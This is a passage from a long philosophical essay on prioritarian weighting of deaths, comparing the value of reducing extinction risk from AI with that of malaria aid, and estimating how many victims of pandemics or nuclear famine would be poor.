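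Adler defends whole lives against both arguments. In one of his examples, two people each get either 10 units of welfare in one period and 20 in the next, or 15 in both. Each person's lifetime total is 30 either way, so someone who cares about whole lives will be indifferent, but a momentary prioritarian will prefer the even pattern. This preference can make people worse off. With the square root as g, a momentary prioritarian would rather give someone 14.6 units in both periods than 10 followed by 20, although her total falls from 30 to 29.2. It is hard to see this as concern for the worse off, since she is the only person affected and she ends up with less.

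Adler also doubts that people have definite levels of welfare at each moment that could be combined into the welfare of a life. Some of what makes a life go well, such as raising a child or finishing a long piece of work, does not happen at a moment. He also reports an argument of John Broome's that does not depend on prioritarianism. If every year of life is equally good, it seems better for one person to live 80 years than for two people to live 40 each. Anyone who first totals the welfare at each moment, without regard to whose it is, cannot explain why.

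The painkiller case is strong, but it concerns the relief of suffering. Death makes someone's life shorter than it would have been, which is a fact about her life as a whole. The momentary view also has to assign a level of welfare to people who no longer exist, and zero is more a convenient choice than a description of how they are faring. The whole-life view therefore seems better for valuing deaths. Someone torn between the two views could give some weight to each, but would then need a higher γ on the whole-life part for the poor woman's death to count for more.

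### Simulated deaths in the United States

Incomes change with age, and risks of death differ between rich and poor at every age, so the formula for constant welfare is only an approximation. Adler and colleagues therefore simulated the effect with American data, in work that Hammitt and Treich also present. They divided the population into fifths by income and followed the median person in each fifth from age 20 to 100, using census income figures and official life tables adjusted for income. This is the simulation that sets the zero level at $1,000. They then calculated the social value of risk reduction, which is how much social welfare rises when one person's chance of dying falls slightly.

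| Method | Value for the richest fifth divided by value for the poorest |
|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life, at age 40 | about 30 |
| Utilitarian | 2.5 to 3 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The ratios for γ = 1 are close to the ratio in the worked example, where the better-off man's death counted about 1.3 times as much as the poor woman's. They are above 1 largely because richer Americans live longer. The choice of γ made more difference than whether g applied to expected welfare or to final outcomes.

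Adler and colleagues conclude that moderate inequality aversion fits many people's belief that income should make no difference in saving lives but youth should. Adler repeats the analysis with newer data and finds a similar pattern. At γ = 1, the values for 30-year-olds are almost identical in all five income groups, while among 60-year-olds the value is 20% higher for the richest fifth than for the poorest. The utilitarian gap between the richest and poorest fifths is about twofold, smaller than in the earlier analysis. At γ = 2, the death of a 20-year-old in the poorest fifth counts for almost twice as much as that of a 20-year-old in the richest.

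He also asks how much it would be worth paying to lower the average risk of death by one in 100,000, if everyone bore the same cost. A utilitarian would pay up to $50 a person if the reduction were the same for everyone, but only $36 if it all went to the poorest fifth. A prioritarian with γ = 1 would pay almost the same for either policy, $65 for the equal reduction and $63 for the one that goes to the poor. With γ = 2, the amounts are $94 and $118. So even a fairly strong priority for the worse off makes reducing risk for the poor only about a quarter more valuable than reducing it equally for everyone, at least within the United States.

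The simulation probably undervalues poor people's lives because it assumes that nobody moves between income groups, so a poor 25-year-old stays poor until death. In reality, some poor 25-year-olds will do better later, and a death counts most when the person has had a poor past and would have had a good future.

### The comparison between countries

Welfare differs much more between countries than between American income groups, and the differences between countries depend much more on the zero level. The next table compares the two 25-year-olds from the earlier comparison, a West African on $3 a day with 43 years left and a Western European on $30 a day with 58 years left. It gives the priority-weighted loss from the West African's death as a multiple of the loss from the European's.

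| γ | Zero level at $300 | Zero level at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 24 |

At γ = 1, the zero level makes no difference, which is a considerable practical advantage because estimates of it are so poor. A prioritarian who accepts γ = 1 needs to know only the two people's ages and how long each would have lived, provided that both lives are worth living and welfare stays constant from year to year.

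The zero level matters when γ is above or below 1, but in opposite directions. If a utilitarian and a prioritarian with γ = 2 both think that the lives of the poor are barely above zero, the utilitarian will give their deaths almost no weight and the prioritarian will give them enormous weight. The two could agree on every fact about the West African's life and still differ by a factor of more than 800 in the weight they give her death relative to the European's.

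The figure of 24 should make prioritarians uncomfortable. At γ = 2, if someone's yearly welfare falls to a tenth of what it was, she loses a tenth as much by dying, but her death counts for ten times as much. The formula therefore gives the greatest weight to the deaths of people whose lives are barely worth living. If their welfare falls slightly further, below zero, death is no longer a loss to them and the formula stops working. Giving a poor person's loss more weight is reasonable, but the weight should not grow without limit as the loss shrinks to zero.

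One remedy is to add a constant to everyone's lifetime welfare before applying g. If the constant is 20 units, the death of the poor woman in the worked example counts 1.6 times as much as the better-off man's at γ = 2, down from 2.6. More importantly, the value lost in a death then approaches zero as the life approaches the point at which it is not worth living. But somebody has to choose the constant, and the remedy gives up a useful property of the standard function: multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number never changes the ranking of outcomes. The alternative is to keep the standard function but distrust its results for people whose lifetime welfare is near zero. In that case the $300 column is a better guide than the $1,000 column, which already looked implausible.

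People in poor countries are also younger on average, and prioritarians give extra weight to those who would die young. Comparing two people of the same age therefore understates how much the average death in a poor country would count.

### What people accept

Because the threshold is so important, it would help to know which γ people endorse. Surveys have not produced an agreed answer, and some of their results cast doubt on whether a positive γ can describe everyone's views. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, review surveys and laboratory experiments in which participants had money at stake. A large fraction of the participants rejected the Pigou-Dalton principle, which all prioritarians accept. Under this principle, any lossless transfer that narrows the gap between two people is an improvement. No positive γ, however low, can describe the views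 of someone who rejects it.

Participants also cared a good deal about why incomes differed, whereas a prioritarian total depends only on how well off people are. They chose differently when they imagined being a planner dividing things among others than when they imagined being behind a veil of ignorance, where they did not know which position would be their own. A γ estimated behind the veil would partly measure how people feel about taking risks themselves, which may have little to do with how much they think the worse off should count. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that a majority would not necessarily support prioritarian policies. These findings don't justify presenting γ = 1 or γ = 2 as the public's own value, though they don't show that prioritarianism is false.

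Questions about money do little to narrow down γ. Adler calculates what share of a small income transfer must reach the recipient for the transfer to be an improvement. When the money moves from the middle fifth of Americans to the poorest fifth, a utilitarian requires at least 53 per cent to arrive, since a dollar is worth more to a poorer person. A prioritarian requires 44 per cent at γ = 1 and 37 per cent at γ = 2. Few people have opinions about redistribution precise enough to distinguish 44 from 37 per cent, yet for the two 30-year-olds, the same change in γ raises the loss from the poor woman's death from 0.79 times the loss from the man's to 2.6 times.

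Choices that involve welfare directly may be more informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts a case from Thomas Nagel that Parfit used to introduce prioritarianism. A parent can move to a suburb, which is better for a healthy child, or to a city, where a second child could get treatment for a serious condition. In Parfit's numbers, the children would have 25 and 9 units in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher total, so a utilitarian parent would move there. With the standard function, a prioritarian parent would move to the city only if γ is above about 1.9. So anyone who is sure that the parent should choose the city, and who takes these numbers literally, must accept a γ at which the poor 30-year-old's death counts at least 2.3 times as much as the better-off man's.

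Most people who favour the city probably don't take the numbers literally. They are thinking of a sick child and a healthy one, and may suspect that treatment would do more than one unit of good. The example still shows that a γ near 2 is not extreme, since it follows from a judgement many readers have found attractive.

Adler and colleagues argue that γ = 1 fits the public's resistance to valuing the lives of the rich more highly, and they treat this as a point in favour of moderate inequality aversion. But it is weak evidence for γ = 1, because people who object to pricing lives by income may simply believe that everyone has an equal claim to be saved, which doesn't require a priority function. If they were prioritarians with γ = 1, they would also have to accept that the poor woman's death counts for 0.79 of the man's because she would have died younger anyway. Many of them would presumably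 reject that too.

### Whether any value of γ is privileged

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes in a single way, whereas prioritarianism is a family of rankings, one for each choice of g. A critic can reasonably complain that this makes it too easy to get the answer one wants. Someone who wants the deaths of the poor to count for more can set γ at 2, or at 3, where the poor woman's death counts for 8 times the man's, and someone who wants them to count for less can set it at 0.5. The idea that the worse off matter more doesn't favour any of these numbers over the others.

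Prioritarians can partly justify their choice of weights with axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that a ranking based only on people's welfare must be prioritarian if it meets three conditions: it favors transfers that narrow a welfare gap without reducing total welfare, it ignores people whom the choice does not affect, and it does not jump when welfare changes very slightly. So the choice of the prioritarian family is not arbitrary for those who accept the conditions. But every positive γ meets all three, so they don't settle which γ is right, and the value of a poor person's death depends on γ.

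Each value of γ also has consequences elsewhere, some of them hard to accept. In the wasteful transfers described earlier, from someone with a lifetime total of 60 to someone with a total of 20, the tolerable loss is almost 89 per cent at γ = 2 and more than 99 per cent at γ = 5. Few people would destroy 99 units of one person's welfare to give a single unit to someone else whose life is already worth living. This counts strongly against a γ of 5 and to some extent against 2. Such judgements don't yield a precise value for γ, but they can still count against some values, just as we can judge a broken leg worse than a headache without knowing how many headaches would be equally bad.

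A utilitarian may reply that zero is different from the other values because it counts welfare without any adjustment. If a welfare scale already reflects how much each gain matters to the person who receives it, it is fair to ask what the additional weight represents. The prioritarian's answer is that it represents how much the gain matters morally, which can differ from how much it matters to her. Setting γ = 0 is also a substantive position. It implies that a unit of welfare matters equally whether it goes to someone with a total of 20 or a total of 60, and many people find that harder to believe than any particular γ between 0.5 and 2.

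Within that range, the poor 30-year-old's death counts between 0.43 and 2.6 times as much as the better-off man's. A prioritarian who is unsure about γ therefore cannot tell which death is worse, but she can be more confident that the utilitarian figure of 0.23 is too low, because every positive γ raises it in this example.

She also has to use the same γ for everything. If she sets it at 2 because she thinks a catastrophe would be especially bad for people who have had very little, she also has to use 2 for a child with malaria, who has had even less. A high γ raises the value of preventing the deaths of the poor in a catastrophe, but it may raise the value of bed nets by more.

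## A small risk to everyone compared with deaths already happening

The weights worked out so far apply to deaths that actually happen. Bed nets prevent some of these deaths every year, while work on AI risk slightly lowers the chance that everyone dies at once. If that work lowered the chance by one in a million, the expected number of deaths among the world's 8 billion people would fall by 8,000, but the work would almost certainly save nobody. A prioritarian comparing it with aid has to decide whether 8,000 expected deaths are as bad as 8,000 certain ones.

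### Ex post and ex ante values

A utilitarian can add up welfare across people and then take the expectation, or do it the other way round, and get the same total. For a prioritarian the order matters, because g is curved. Ex post prioritarianism applies g to the lifetime welfare people end up with and then takes the expectation. Ex ante prioritarianism applies g to each person's expected lifetime welfare. If someone's lifetime welfare will be A if she survives the year and D if she dies, and her chance of dying is q, she contributes to the social total:

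ex post: (1 − q) × g(A) + q × g(D)

ex ante: g(E), where E = (1 − q) × A + q × D

In Hammitt and Treich's analysis, the social value of reducing her risk is then:

ex post: g(A) − g(D)

ex ante: g′(E) × (A − D), where g′ is the slope of g

The ex post value is the weighted loss from her death, which does not depend on q. Multiplying that loss by the change in probability is therefore exact for a change of any size. Lowering each of a million similar people's risk of death by one in a million is worth the same as saving one of them from certain death.

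The ex ante value depends on how much danger the person was already in. The next table uses the poor woman of 30 from the earlier example, who has one unit of welfare a year and would otherwise die at 65, so A is 65 and D is 30. The table sets γ at 1.

| Her chance of dying this year | Ex post value | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.773 | 0.539 |
| 1% | 0.773 | 0.541 |
| 50% | 0.773 | 0.737 |
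| 99% | 0.773 | 1.15 |

Adler and colleagues prove that, between two people with the same wealth, ex ante prioritarianism always puts more value on reducing the risk of the one in greater danger. Poor people generally have higher death rates, so this favours them, but ordinary differences in mortality have little effect. Raising the woman's risk tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, adds only half a per cent to the value. (Higher death rates in later years can push the value either way, because they also reduce what she would lose by dying now.)

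The effect is large only for people close to death. Saving the woman from certain death is worth 0.773 on either view. Ex ante, preventing the same number of expected deaths spread over many people at low risk is worth about 0.54. The certain death therefore counts 1.4 times as much at γ = 1, and just over twice as much at γ = 2. This strengthens the case for treating a child who already has severe malaria, but adds little to the case for bed nets, since most children who sleep under one would have survived without it.

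In another respect, the ex ante view lowers the value of bed nets relative to preventing extinction, because many of the people nets save are small children, and the ex ante view gives them less priority. Suppose a five-year-old girl also has one unit a year and would live to 65. Ex post, at γ = 1, her death counts 3.3 times as much as the 30-year-old's, because it would leave her with so short a life. Ex ante, if both have a 1 per cent risk, it counts only 1.7 times as much, which is also the utilitarian ratio. Her expected lifetime is nearly a full one, so she gets hardly any priority for being young.

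Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a good reason to reject the ex ante view. He imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of welfare will be much worse than without the change. But if nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante prioritarian has to call the change harmless, even though she knows she will think either outcome a disaster.

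Her best answer is that only the ex ante view explains why, when Ann and Bob want a prize equally, tossing a coin for it is fairer than giving it to Ann. An ex post prioritarian can reply that having had a fair chance is itself part of how well Bob's life goes. That reply is a little convenient, but accepting it is easier than approving of a change that is certain to make things worse.

### One certain death or a small chance that everyone dies

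Suppose there are N identical people. In one case, there is a 1/N chance that all of them die, and otherwise they all live. In the other, exactly one of them, chosen at random, dies. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is one and each person's risk of dying is 1/N.

For a utilitarian, the expected loss in the first case is 1/N × N × (A − D) = A − D, the same as in the second. For an ex post prioritarian, the expected loss is g(A) − g(D) in both cases. An ex ante prioritarian considers only each person's expected welfare, which is A − (A − D)/N in both cases. All three are therefore indifferent between the two cases.

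The table shows the totals for ten people like the poor woman, with γ = 1. The last two rows use rules that are not indifferent.

| Rule | One-in-ten chance that all ten die | One of the ten certain to die |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 615 | 615 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 40.97 | 40.97 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 41.19 | 41.19 |
| Logarithm of the utilitarian total | 6.400 | 6.422 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 61.5 | 60.2 |

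The first three rules are sums over people, so how much one person's death changes the total doesn't depend on who else dies. An ex post prioritarian can therefore treat 8,000 expected deaths from extinction as equal to 8,000 certain deaths from malaria, provided the victims are alike. If they aren't, she needs to adjust for age and welfare, but not for the extinction deaths all happening together.

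### Making mass death count for more

Many people feel that the one-in-ten chance of losing everyone is worse than the single death. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for a higher probability of fewer deaths over a lower probability of more, when the expected number is the same. Adler and colleagues show that one can include this preference by applying a second concave function to the social total in each outcome before taking the expectation. When that function is a logarithm, as in the fourth row of the table, the shared risk is as bad as losing 48 units of welfare for certain, and the single death is as bad as losing 35.

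One argument for this comes from a debate about whether a particle-collider experiment might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that rational people are usually averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance, and infers that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. But people insure their houses because losing a thousand dollars hurts more when they have little left. The billionth victim loses no more by dying than the first, so risk aversion about the number of deaths needs a separate argument.

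Catastrophe aversion also makes the value of saving someone depend on what happens to other people. In an example from Adler and colleagues, a policy saves Joe from an event that would kill him. With a logarithm as the second function, saving him is worth 1.6 times as much if Jane and Sally die in the event as if they survive.

For anyone concerned about the poor, a more serious problem is that aversion to catastrophes can favour concentrating risk on a few people. Hammitt and Treich illustrate this result, which Ralph Keeney proved in 1980, by comparing two cases. In the first, N people each face an independent 1/N risk of death. In the second, two people each face a risk of one half and nobody else faces any. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but at most two people can die in the second. Someone averse to catastrophes must therefore prefer the second case, and in practice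 the two people at risk would often be poor.

Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, find a similar conflict when nobody knows how the risks are connected. If a planner fully protects two buildings from an earthquake and leaves a third to collapse, the loss is exactly one building. If she gives each building a two-thirds chance of standing, the expected loss is still one, but anywhere from zero to three buildings may collapse. They also note earlier work in which the conflict can disappear when risks depend on each other. Extinction is a case of complete dependence, and everybody already shares the risk, so reducing it doesn't require concentrating danger on anyone. The difficulty arises when the same rule also has to cover malaria and road safety.

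Hammitt and Treich cite a review that found that most studies of public attitudes do not support catastrophe aversion. Most people would presumably still say that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Fleurbaey thinks catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only because they worry about generations who might never exist, and he calls its appeal an "illusion" when a calculation already includes everyone relevant.

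One can test this by imagining a generation that knows it will be the last. Its members face either a 1 per cent chance that all of them die this year or the certain death of 1 per cent of them, picked at random. Each person has the same risk of dying either way, but only the second case leaves survivors to grieve. Thomas Schelling observed that a family may prefer to fly on one plane for this reason. Since no future generations are at stake, it is hard to see why the shared risk should be worse. If a catastrophe killed most people but not everyone, any misery among the survivors could be counted as a loss of their welfare, without a second function.

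### Making shared death count for less

Fleurbaey's own rule leans the other way. For each possible outcome, he finds the equally distributed equivalent, the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. With the priority function, it is

g⁻¹(the average of g(w) across people)

where g⁻¹ reverses g. He then takes the expected value of this level. In the ten-person example, the equivalent is 65 if everyone lives and 30 if everyone dies, so the shared risk has an expected value of 61.5. If one person dies for certain, the equivalent is 60.2. The shared risk is better on this rule because people who die together end up equal, whereas the single victim ends up far worse off than the other nine.

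The rule answers a real objection to ex post prioritarianism. Suppose everyone can either have 60 units of welfare for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of giving everyone 40 or everyone 85. The gamble gives each person higher expected welfare and cannot create inequality, but an ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 would reject it. Fleurbaey thinks that when people are sure to share the same fate, society has no reason to be more cautious on their behalf than their expected welfare warrants.

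His rule lowers the value of preventing extinction. If all 8 billion people were like the poor woman, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths. At γ = 1, that risk would be only as bad as 56 million certain deaths among people who otherwise survive, and at γ = 2, only as bad as 37 million. For a donor who accepted this, AI work would match aid only if it saved about 1.4 times as many expected lives at γ = 1, or 2.2 times as many at γ = 2.

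But people who die together would not end up equal, because they are not the same age. Suppose a poor girl of five has one unit of welfare a year and 60 years left to live, and a rich man of 70 has three units a year and ten years left. If both die now, she ends with 5 units and he ends with 210, which is 42 times as much. The rule still ranks a one-half chance that both die as slightly better than the certain death of one of them, chosen at random.

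The equivalent also depends on everyone included in the average, even people whom the choice cannot affect. If the average includes past generations, the value of reducing a risk today depends partly on how well medieval peasants lived. Fleurbaey accepts that this is a problem but suggests that leaving out the dead may do little harm in practice. The evaluation then depends on when one makes it. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that if his rule ignores the welfare of the dead, it must be either utilitarian or of a special multiplicative form that works only if people's welfare stays within certain limits.

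The rule also conflicts with the prioritarian idea that a person's weight depends only on her own welfare. The poor woman loses just as much by dying if her neighbours die too, so it is odd to discount her death because of theirs. An egalitarian might welcome the discount, but a prioritarian has good reason to keep the ex post sum and to accept that it will sometimes be too cautious about gambles that everyone shares.

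### The contractualist challenge

All of these rules add up gains across people. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues from T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, which does not let people combine their complaints into a bigger one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. On Scanlon's view, we should free him however many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

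Rethink Priorities extends this to probabilities. In its example, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1 per cent chance each. One can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation and helping Amy only half a death, but Amy's claim is much stronger than that of any one of the others, so one should probably help her. The post adds that, on a common assumption, efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one in ten thousand. A child at high risk of dying from malaria has a far stronger claim than anyone whose risk falls by so little.

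Prioritarians reply that claims add up. Lowering 8 billion people's risk of death by one in ten thousand prevents 800,000 deaths in expectation. The child may well have the strongest single claim, but prioritarians can calculate how much stronger it is. The poor five-year-old's death counts 3.3 times as much as the poor 30-year-old's at γ = 1 and about ten times as much at γ = 2, and both ratios are far smaller than 800,000.

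If Amy and the other 200 are all like the poor woman, an ex ante prioritarian would also help the 200 rather than Amy, unless γ were above about 7.8. To a utilitarian or an ex post prioritarian, helping the 200 is worth four times as much as helping Amy. To an ex ante prioritarian, it is worth 3.4 times as much at γ = 1 and 2.9 times at γ = 2.

If we add claims together, the small losses of enough viewers outweigh the technician's pain, and the sum favours leaving him on the wires. Priority weights only raise the number of viewers required. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a common diagnosis of what goes wrong, which is that nobody experiences the sum of the viewers' losses. A prioritarian can answer that extinction is different, because each person stands to lose her life rather than ten minutes of football. The contractualist will say that a tiny risk of death is also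 a small burden, and people do run such risks for modest benefits. But if extinction happens, 8 billion people each lose about as much as Amy would have lost.

Contractualism also has trouble with small risks. Someone who knew only that she was one of the 201 people would have a 1 per cent chance of dying if the policy was to help Amy, and a 0.25 per cent chance if it was to help the others. Amy can object that she knows who she is. But a commenter on the forum version of *If contractualism then AMF* points out that contractualism is a broad family of views, some of which are equivalent to classical utilitarianism.

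Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises a wider objection. Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, and she argues that the principles contractualists propose either are aggregation under another name or would forbid all such conduct. Rethink Priorities' version of contractualism has an answer for mass vaccination, because each person can expect to benefit from it even though it will seriously harm a few. That answer is harder to give for a lorry that puts a pedestrian at risk while carrying goods she will never buy.

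The argument also applies less clearly to bed nets than to Amy. Rethink Priorities grants that a donor protects a large pool of children, and that each child's risk may fall only slightly. Suppose a net lowers a child's chance of dying by three in a thousand. That is 30 times the one-in-ten-thousand reduction, but a programme that cut the near-term risk of extinction by one percentage point would give everybody alive a stronger claim than the child's. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI work would take priority if the risk were high enough and the work effective enough, though it doubts that most people hold such views.

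An ex post contractualist can defend bed nets by appealing to the claim of whichever child would die without one, rather than to the risk any particular child faces. Across thousands of nets, there is almost certainly such a child. By contrast, the chance that work to prevent extinction saves anyone is no larger than the reduction in the probability of extinction. The contractualist is therefore not indifferent in the case of N people, where the certain death of one creates a full-strength claim and the shared risk creates N claims, each discounted to 1/N.

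Prioritarians can sometimes make the same choice as contractualists, but for a different reason. In one of Curran's cases, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe for a country of 100 million. The research saves 50 people in expectation. Suppose the patients are poor five-year-olds and the people in the country are all like the better-off man of 30 from the earlier example. At γ = 1, the ten children's deaths count as much as 26 of the men's, so an ex post prioritarian funds the research. At γ = 2, they count as much as 266, so she treats the children because they have had so little life.

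## How many of the dead would be poor

Whether the philanthropist should pay for the research or the treatment depended on who was at risk in each case. Extinction would kill everyone, so the poor would make up the same share of the dead as they do of the living. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about a tenth of humanity, live on less than $3.00 a day. About 3.7 billion, nearly half, live on less than $8.30 a day, the line the Bank uses for upper-middle-income countries.

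The extremely poor are also young. The World Bank's *Child Poverty*, a joint study with UNICEF, estimates that 412 million of them were under 18 in 2024. Children make up about half of the extremely poor but only 30 per cent of the world's population.

The figure of 811 million is a nowcast, which the Bank made by projecting the most recent household surveys forward using forecasts of economic growth. The Bank also revises its estimates for past years as it gets new data. In September 2025 the World Bank (2025) raised its poverty rate for 2024 from 10.0 to 10.3 per cent, after adding new data for several countries, including Nigeria. The following March the World Bank (2026) raised it to 10.4 per cent, or 847 million people, mainly because of a new survey in Pakistan. That September the World Bank (2026) lowered it to 10.1 per cent, or 824 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia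 replaced an extrapolation.

The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* (2026) gives 826 million for 2026, 15 million more than the Bank's latest figure. The difference hardly matters here because it is less than 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

### The poor's share of the weighted loss

To turn the headcount into a share of the loss, suppose that every extremely poor person is like the poor woman of 30 from the earlier example, and everyone else is like the better-off man. If p is the fraction of people who are poor, and r is the cost of her death as a share of his, then

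poor people's share of the loss = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

Of 8.3 billion people, 811 million are poor, so p is 0.098. At γ = 0, r is 0.23 and the share is 2.5 per cent.

The next table also shows two ways of widening the definition of poverty to include everyone living on less than $8.30 a day. The third column treats all 3.7 billion of these people as if they were the poor woman. That is too pessimistic about someone on $8 a day, so the last column puts people living on between $3 and $8.30 a day in a middle group, who have two units of welfare a year and die at 72.

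| γ | Under $3 | Under $8.30, all like the poor woman | Under $8.30, with a middle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 26% | 34% |
| 1 | 8% | 39% | 41% |
| 2 | 22% | 68% | 57% |

On the narrow definition, most of the weighted loss falls on people who are not poor, even at γ = 3, where the extremely poor account for slightly under half of it. A prioritarian can therefore say that extinction would be especially bad for the extremely poor, but not that their deaths are the main reason to prevent it. On the wider definition, she can say that the deaths of the poor are the main reason if γ is around 2. The choice of poverty line matters about as much as the choice of γ, even though someone living on $8.20 a day is not much worse off than someone living on $8.40.

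These shares are probably too low, because everyone in the example is 30. Suppose instead that half of the extremely poor are nine years old, as are 28 per cent of everyone else, which is roughly the proportion of children in each group. The extremely poor then account for 3 per cent of the loss at γ = 0, 10 per cent at γ = 1 and 30 per cent at γ = 2. (One can't simply put in everyone's true age. With the standard function, the death of a newborn is infinitely bad when γ is 1 or more.)

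A headcount also leaves out people who used to be poor. China had about a billion people in extreme poverty in 1990 and almost none by 2015, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. Many of them are alive today, but none are among the 811 million. For a prioritarian, their deaths can count for more than those of people who have always been poor.

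### Catastrophes that leave survivors

If a catastrophe killed only part of humanity, the poor might die at a higher or lower rate than other people. The table shows how their share of the weighted loss would change, using the narrow definition of poverty and counting only deaths.

| Death rate of the extremely poor | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of others | 1.2% | 4% | 12% |
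| The same | 2.5% | 8% | 22% |
| Twice that of others | 4.8% | 15% | 36% |

Which row is closest to the truth depends on what kills people.

#### A pandemic

AI might help someone design and release a pathogen. The best recent evidence on how pandemic deaths divide between rich and poor countries comes from COVID-19, although it killed far fewer people than the disasters at issue here. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that 14.83 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years. Deaths were 22 per cent higher than expected in the Americas but only 8 per cent higher in Africa.

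*COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics* divides a slightly earlier WHO estimate by income. Lower-middle-income countries had 7.87 million excess deaths, upper-middle-income countries 4.24 million, high-income countries 2.16 million and low-income countries 0.64 million. Low-income countries have about 9 per cent of the world's people but had 4 per cent of the deaths, less than half their share.

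COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and poor countries have few of them, so a low death rate in a poor country would not show that poverty protects people from pandemics. According to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, people aged 60 and over accounted for 82 per cent of the estimated excess deaths. Of the deaths in that age group, 52 per cent were in lower-middle-income countries, where fewer than a third of the world's over-60s live. Older people in poorer countries therefore seem to have died at well above the average rate for their age group.

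The African figures are also uncertain. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly death records for only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region, and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Where records are better, excess death rates were mostly highest in middle-income countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts excess deaths at 270 per 100,000 people in central and eastern Europe and central Asia, 199 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 90 in high-income countries.

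An engineered disease could kill the young as well as the old. Shulman and Thornley point out that rabies and septicaemic plague kill almost everyone who goes untreated. In a pandemic like that, survival would depend on getting drugs, protective equipment and eventually a vaccine, and the poor would probably get them last. Some remote villages might escape infection, but it seems more likely than not that the poor would die at a higher rate than other people, despite the pattern in COVID-19.

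#### A nuclear war followed by famine

AI-assisted military systems could help to start a nuclear war, and the famine afterwards might kill many more people than the bombs. In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University published the best-known model of such a famine. In the model, burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years. Xia's team used a climate model to estimate the cooling, fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, once it had eaten its stores. They assumed that countries stop trading food and that each shares out what it has to keep as many people alive as possible.

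The team modelled six war scenarios. In the worst, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and the war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The bombs kill 360 million people, and by the end of the second year about 5.3 billion others have no food, out of a population of 6.7 billion based on 2010 data. In the largest war between India and Pakistan, which produces 47 million tonnes of soot, the bombs kill 164 million people and 2.5 billion others have no food by the end of the second year.

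The losses differ greatly between countries. The table shows the change in available calories in the second year, assuming that people eat half the grain that would otherwise feed animals.

| Country | India–Pakistan war | US–Russia war |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −79% | −99% |
| Russia | −89% | −99% |
| China | −82% | −99.6% |
| Pakistan | −16% | −84% |
| India | −18% | −65% |
| World | −37% | −77% |

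(These figures leave out the damage from the bombs themselves, which for India and Pakistan would obviously be severe in a war between them.)

Cooling does the most harm to farming in the far north, where it is already cold. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) reported that starvation would be worst in places like Canada and much of Europe, and least severe in countries like Argentina and Australia. About 71 per cent of the extremely poor live in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division, so the climate effects alone might harm them less than people in rich countries.

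But hunger depends on money as well as harvests. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, although farms produced more than enough food for everyone. If trade continued after a war, rich countries that had lost their crops would try to buy food from countries that still had some, and poor families there would have to outbid them. If trade stopped, African and Middle Eastern countries that rely on imports would be in serious trouble, as Xia's team acknowledge. They also expect countries to share food unequally among their own people, although their calculation assumes otherwise. So it is unclear whether the extremely poor would die at a higher or lower rate than others.

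The size of the famine is also in dispute. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts these results with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that the famine after a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman thinks a nuclear winter of this kind is less likely than Rodriguez does, expects the two sides to use fewer warheads and is more hopeful about emergency measures. He and Thornley still expect casualties in the billions. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* notes that nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so all such work depends on climate models and on guesses about how many cities would burn. Xia's team left out some factors that would reduce the death toll, such as greenhouses, hardier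 crops and food from seaweed, and others that would increase it, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

If Reisner and colleagues are right, most of the victims would be near the targets. In a war between the United States and Russia, very few of them would be extremely poor.

#### A collapse of trade and infrastructure

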